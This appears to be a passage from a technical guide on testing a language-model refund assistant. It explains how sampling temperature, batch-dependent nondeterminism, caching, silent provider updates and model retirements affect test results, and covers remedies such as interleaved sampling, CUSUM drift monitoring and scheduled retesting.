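If a token has probability pᵢ at temperature 1, its probability at temperature T is pᵢ^(1/T) divided by the sum of all the pⱼ^(1/T). Suppose the refund decision is a single token and the probabilities so far are for temperature 1. Temperature 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 1, so the probability of approval under phrasing A rises from 0.70 to 0.49/0.54, or about 0.907. At temperature 0, the sampler always picks the most likely token.

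| Temperature | Approval for A | Approval for B | Gap | Agreement between A and B | Ratio of escalations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.04 | 0.52 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.907 | 0.874 | 0.033 | 0.80 | 1.6 |
| 0.25 | 0.993 | 0.987 | 0.006 | 0.98 | 2.6 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | – |

The model's scores are the same in every row, but with a tolerance of 0.035, the assistant fails at temperature 1 and passes at 0.5. A verdict therefore holds only for the temperature used in the test. Lowering the temperature can also make one requirement easier to meet and another harder. Here, the gap in approvals disappears. Escalations become rarer under both phrasings, but the ratio between their two probabilities grows, so a limit on ratios, as in differential privacy, becomes harder to meet.

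In longer answers, the formula applies to each token rather than to the decision as a whole. Suppose that at temperature 1 an assistant begins its answer with "Sorry" with probability 0.4, and with "Yes" or "Sure" with probability 0.3 each. If it always refuses after "Sorry" and approves after the other two, it approves 60% of requests. At temperature 0 it refuses every request, because "Sorry" is the most likely first token.

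Testers can no longer choose the temperature for many current models. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the version of its API dated 21 October 2026 rejects requests that set it. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature and log probabilities from requests unless reasoning is switched off, which GPT-6 Astra doesn't allow. Google ignores the temperature setting for Gemini 3.6 Flash, so a script that sets it to 0 gets ordinary samples and no error message. The shop can't change the temperature in deployment either, so its tests at least run at the same temperature its customers get.

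### Why identical requests can differ at temperature 0

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the result. In standard floating-point arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ is 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) is 0.1.

A common explanation for varying answers is that the parallel parts of a graphics processor (GPU) finish in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, rejects this for language models. A GPU that repeats the same matrix multiplication a thousand times gets exactly the same result each time. What changes is the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together:

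1. The server batches whatever requests are waiting, so the batch size depends on the load.
2. With a large batch, each processor core can do whole sums by itself. With a small batch, some cores would be idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and then adds up the subtotals.
3. The different order of additions changes the last digits of the scores.
4. If two tokens have almost the same score, the change can reverse their order. All later tokens then continue a different text.

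Mixture-of-experts models have another source of variation. They send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks. *DiFR* explains that because each subnetwork has limited capacity, the ones a token uses can depend on the other requests in the batch.

Thinking Machines Lab gave a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 distinct completions of 1,000 tokens each. The most common one appeared 78 times, so two randomly chosen completions were identical with probability below 8%. All 1,000 shared the same first 102 tokens, after which 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". A decision at the start of an answer is therefore much more stable than the full text. Models that reason at length before deciding are more affected by this variation. Yuan, Li and colleagues found that small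 rounding differences in early tokens can grow into different chains of thought and affect accuracy (*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 2025).

Rounding won't reverse the order of two tokens with probabilities 0.70 and 0.20, so at temperature 0 it matters mainly for requests where the top tokens are nearly tied. Above temperature 0, rounding changes the probabilities used to sample tokens (*Beyond Reproducibility*, 2026). Fixing the random seed doesn't prevent this, because a seed fixes only the random numbers used for sampling (*The Token Not Taken*, 2026). Language models that judge other models' answers are affected too. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) lists them among the tools whose users wrongly assume that temperature 0 gives reproducible results.

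The remedy is batch-invariant kernels, low-level GPU programs that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With them, all 1,000 completions about Feynman were identical. In Thinking Machines Lab's speed test on a smaller model, generating 1,000 short texts took 55 seconds with these kernels instead of 26, and 42 seconds after the lab improved one kernel.

Two widely used open-source serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, now offer this. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes a beta feature that an operator can switch on with one setting. The feature also makes seeded sampling at temperatures above 0 reproducible. vLLM's developers have tested it on several dozen models, including DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's open-weight models, and warn that it may reduce speed. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* describes a similar mode that works with caching. *LLM-42* (2026) instead proposes generating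 tokens first and then verifying them.

### Answers that depend on each other

Suppose that at temperature 0 a model approves a borderline request when the server is busy and refuses it when the server is quiet, and that the server is busy half the time. Two copies of the request sent together, as when a customer tries twice within a minute, will nearly always get the same decision, but two copies sent at unrelated times, as when two customers ask on different days, will agree only half the time. A HyperPCTL* formula over independent paths describes only the second case, so a tester who sends both requests of each pair together would get the wrong answer.

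Caches can create stronger dependence between answers. If a service stores whole answers and returns them for repeated prompts, a thousand requests may yield only one independent answer. Many servers also store intermediate results for text they have already processed, but this changes only the rounding.

Wald's sequential test is very sensitive to such repetition. The shop's agreement test, with its threshold of 0.5, stops when one kind of pair leads by 115. If every result appears ten times, the lead moves in steps of ten, so a lead of 12 independent results is enough to stop the test. For a true value of 0.49, the probability of wrongly returning "above" then rises from 1% to 38%, or to 9% if every result appears only twice.

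Even weak dependence matters when groups are large. If results arrive in groups of 100 and any two results in a group have a correlation of 0.01, the variance of their total is 1 + 99 × 0.01 = 1.99 times what the test assumes. The error probability is again about 9%.

At ordinary temperatures, batching alone is probably harmless. Chauvin and colleagues, in their work on log probabilities, treated its effect as negligible compared with the randomness of sampling. Routing errors can have larger effects. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a bug that sent about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers from 5 August 2025. The share grew after a load-balancing change on 29 August, and peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August, according to InfoQ (2025). Two other bugs corrupted some outputs during the same weeks.

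If the refund assistant had run on that model, and misrouted requests had led to approval with probability 0.45 instead of 0.70, the overall approval rate in the worst hour would have been 0.84 × 0.70 + 0.16 × 0.45 = 0.66. A tester who sampled phrasing A in July and phrasing B in that hour would have found a gap of 0.04 even if the wording had no effect.

### Changes behind an unchanged name

Provider updates can change behavior much more than rounding does. Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared two explicitly different versions of GPT-4 and found that the share of its code that ran without edits fell from 52% in March 2023 to 10% in June. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) wrongly presents this as a change without a new version. A later study by Kirgis and colleagues is a better example of such a change. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026),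 they tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under one API name that the provider can point to newer versions. In long conversations, the second test showed the opposite balance between harmful and helpful behavior from the first.

Chauvin and colleagues tracked the log probabilities of 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months to find out how common unannounced changes are. They flagged 37 suspected changes, or about 0.86 per endpoint per year, and 34 of these affected open-weight models. They found none on 19 OpenAI endpoints, one on 14 xAI endpoints and two on four Azure endpoints. No provider confirmed a specific change, although Nebius replied that it makes changes regularly.

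A second study, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), found lasting changes on eight of 53 endpoints within 23 days. Together AI's changelog confirms one of these changes, in which the provider began sending requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different model with 14 billion.

A model's system prompt can also change. On three occasions in 2025, Grok ran on the platform X with a modified system prompt. Its developer, xAI, blamed rogue employees for two of these changes and a faulty update for the third.

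A pinned version, a name that always refers to the same weights, prevents silent replacement of the model. But Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* notes that request routing, safety classifiers and sampling logic can still change under a fixed name and sometimes alter behavior slightly. Pinned versions also expire:

| Version | Released | Retired or due to retire | Available for |
|---|---|---|---|
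| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | August 2026 | 12 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | November 2026 | 14 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | December 2026 | 16 months |
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | August 2024 | January 2027 | 29 months |

Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice. OpenAI promises six months for generally available models, but preview models may get as little as two weeks. OpenAI gave three months' notice for GPT-4o.

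### A test that spans two models

Suppose the shop tests both phrasings over four weeks, and after two weeks an update lowers the approval probability by 0.06 under each, so the true gap stays at 0.04. If the shop samples phrasing A before the update and phrasing B after it, it compares 0.70 with 0.60 and finds a gap of 0.10. If the update had raised both probabilities by 0.06, the true gap would still be 0.04, but the shop would have compared 0.70 with 0.72 and concluded that phrasing B does better.

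Interleaving the phrasings in random order within small blocks removes this error without requiring extra answers, because both phrasings are then answered by the old and new models in the same proportions. But the result is an average over the test period. If the gap is 0.01 before the update and 0.07 after it, the average is 0.04, and the assistant passes with a tolerance of 0.05 even though the model now in use violates the requirement.

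Sequential tests also keep counting evidence from before an update. Suppose the agreement test has reached a lead of 80 when an update lowers the agreement probability from 0.54 to 0.49. The lead has to grow by only 35 more for the test to return "above", which will happen about 25% of the time, compared with 1% if the count had started after the update. A tester who learns of an update should therefore restart the count.

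### What a tester can do

| Remedy | Cost | Available to an outside tester? |
|---|---|---|
| Pinned version | none until it retires, then a new test | if the provider offers one |
| Batch-invariant kernels | slower generation | only by running the model |
| Interleaved sampling | no extra answers | yes |
| Test for change over time | a steady stream of answers | yes |
| Bound that allows drift | a less precise result | yes |
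| Scheduled retesting | a full test each time | yes |

A company that runs an open-weight model itself can keep the weights and serving software fixed for as long as it likes. Anyone else can hold only part of this setup fixed, so it makes sense for them to check for changes.

**Tests for change over time.** *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes monitoring as a rule for when to raise an alarm, and notes that the user's prompts, retrieval system and tools can change as well as the model. A standard rule is the CUSUM chart from 1954, which keeps a running score that starts at 0 and is reset to 0 whenever it falls below. To detect a fall in the approval rate from 0.70 to 0.60, each approval adds ln(0.60/0.70), or −0.154, to the score, and each other decision adds ln(0.40/0.30), or 0.288. If the alarm is set at a score of 9.2, false alarms occur at most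 once per 10,000 answers on average, and the chart detects the fall after about 400 answers. A chart designed to detect a fall to 0.66 would need about 2,500 answers.

More sensitive methods test for any change in the model, whether or not it affects refunds. Chauvin and Lalanne prove that as the temperature approaches 0, a small change in the weights becomes very easy to detect from the first token if two tokens tie for the highest score, and nearly undetectable otherwise. Their tool searches for prompts that produce different first tokens in three attempts at temperature 0, and found some on 78% of 131 endpoints. It then sends five such prompts three times each at every check. In tests on models with known small alterations, an altered model scored higher than an unaltered one with probability 0.9, compared with 0.61 for Model Equality Testing at a similar cost. Hourly checks would cost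 about $0.52 per monitored endpoint per year.

GPT-6 Astra offers neither log probabilities nor the low temperature that this method requires, so an outside tester has to rely on differences in ordinary sampled text.

**Bounds that allow drift.** Hoeffding's inequality also holds if the approval probability changes during the test. With 26,492 answers, the observed rate is within 0.01 of the *average* probability over the test period, at 99% confidence. A claim about today's model needs a limit on how fast the probability can change. Suppose it can change by at most 0.001 per day, and the shop samples 1,000 answers daily. Including older answers reduces the sampling error, but they are increasingly out of date. Using about the last 14 days of answers gives the smallest margin, about 0.02. Such a limit is plausible when customers' requests change gradually, but not when a provider replaces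 the model overnight.

**Scheduled retesting.** The twenty-task plan for agents cost about $7,000 with GPT-6 Astra, so running it monthly would cost $84,000 a year. Repeated testing also increases the chance of a false alarm, as testing many phrasings does. If each test has a 1% error rate, an assistant that should pass has an 11% chance of failing a single requirement at least once in twelve monthly tests. Correcting for this increases the number of answers needed to detect a real violation by about 50%. It is cheaper to run a small daily test for change and repeat the full plan only after an alarm or before switching to a new version. If a provider gives 60 days' notice before retiring a model, a four-week test leaves about a month to fix any problems.
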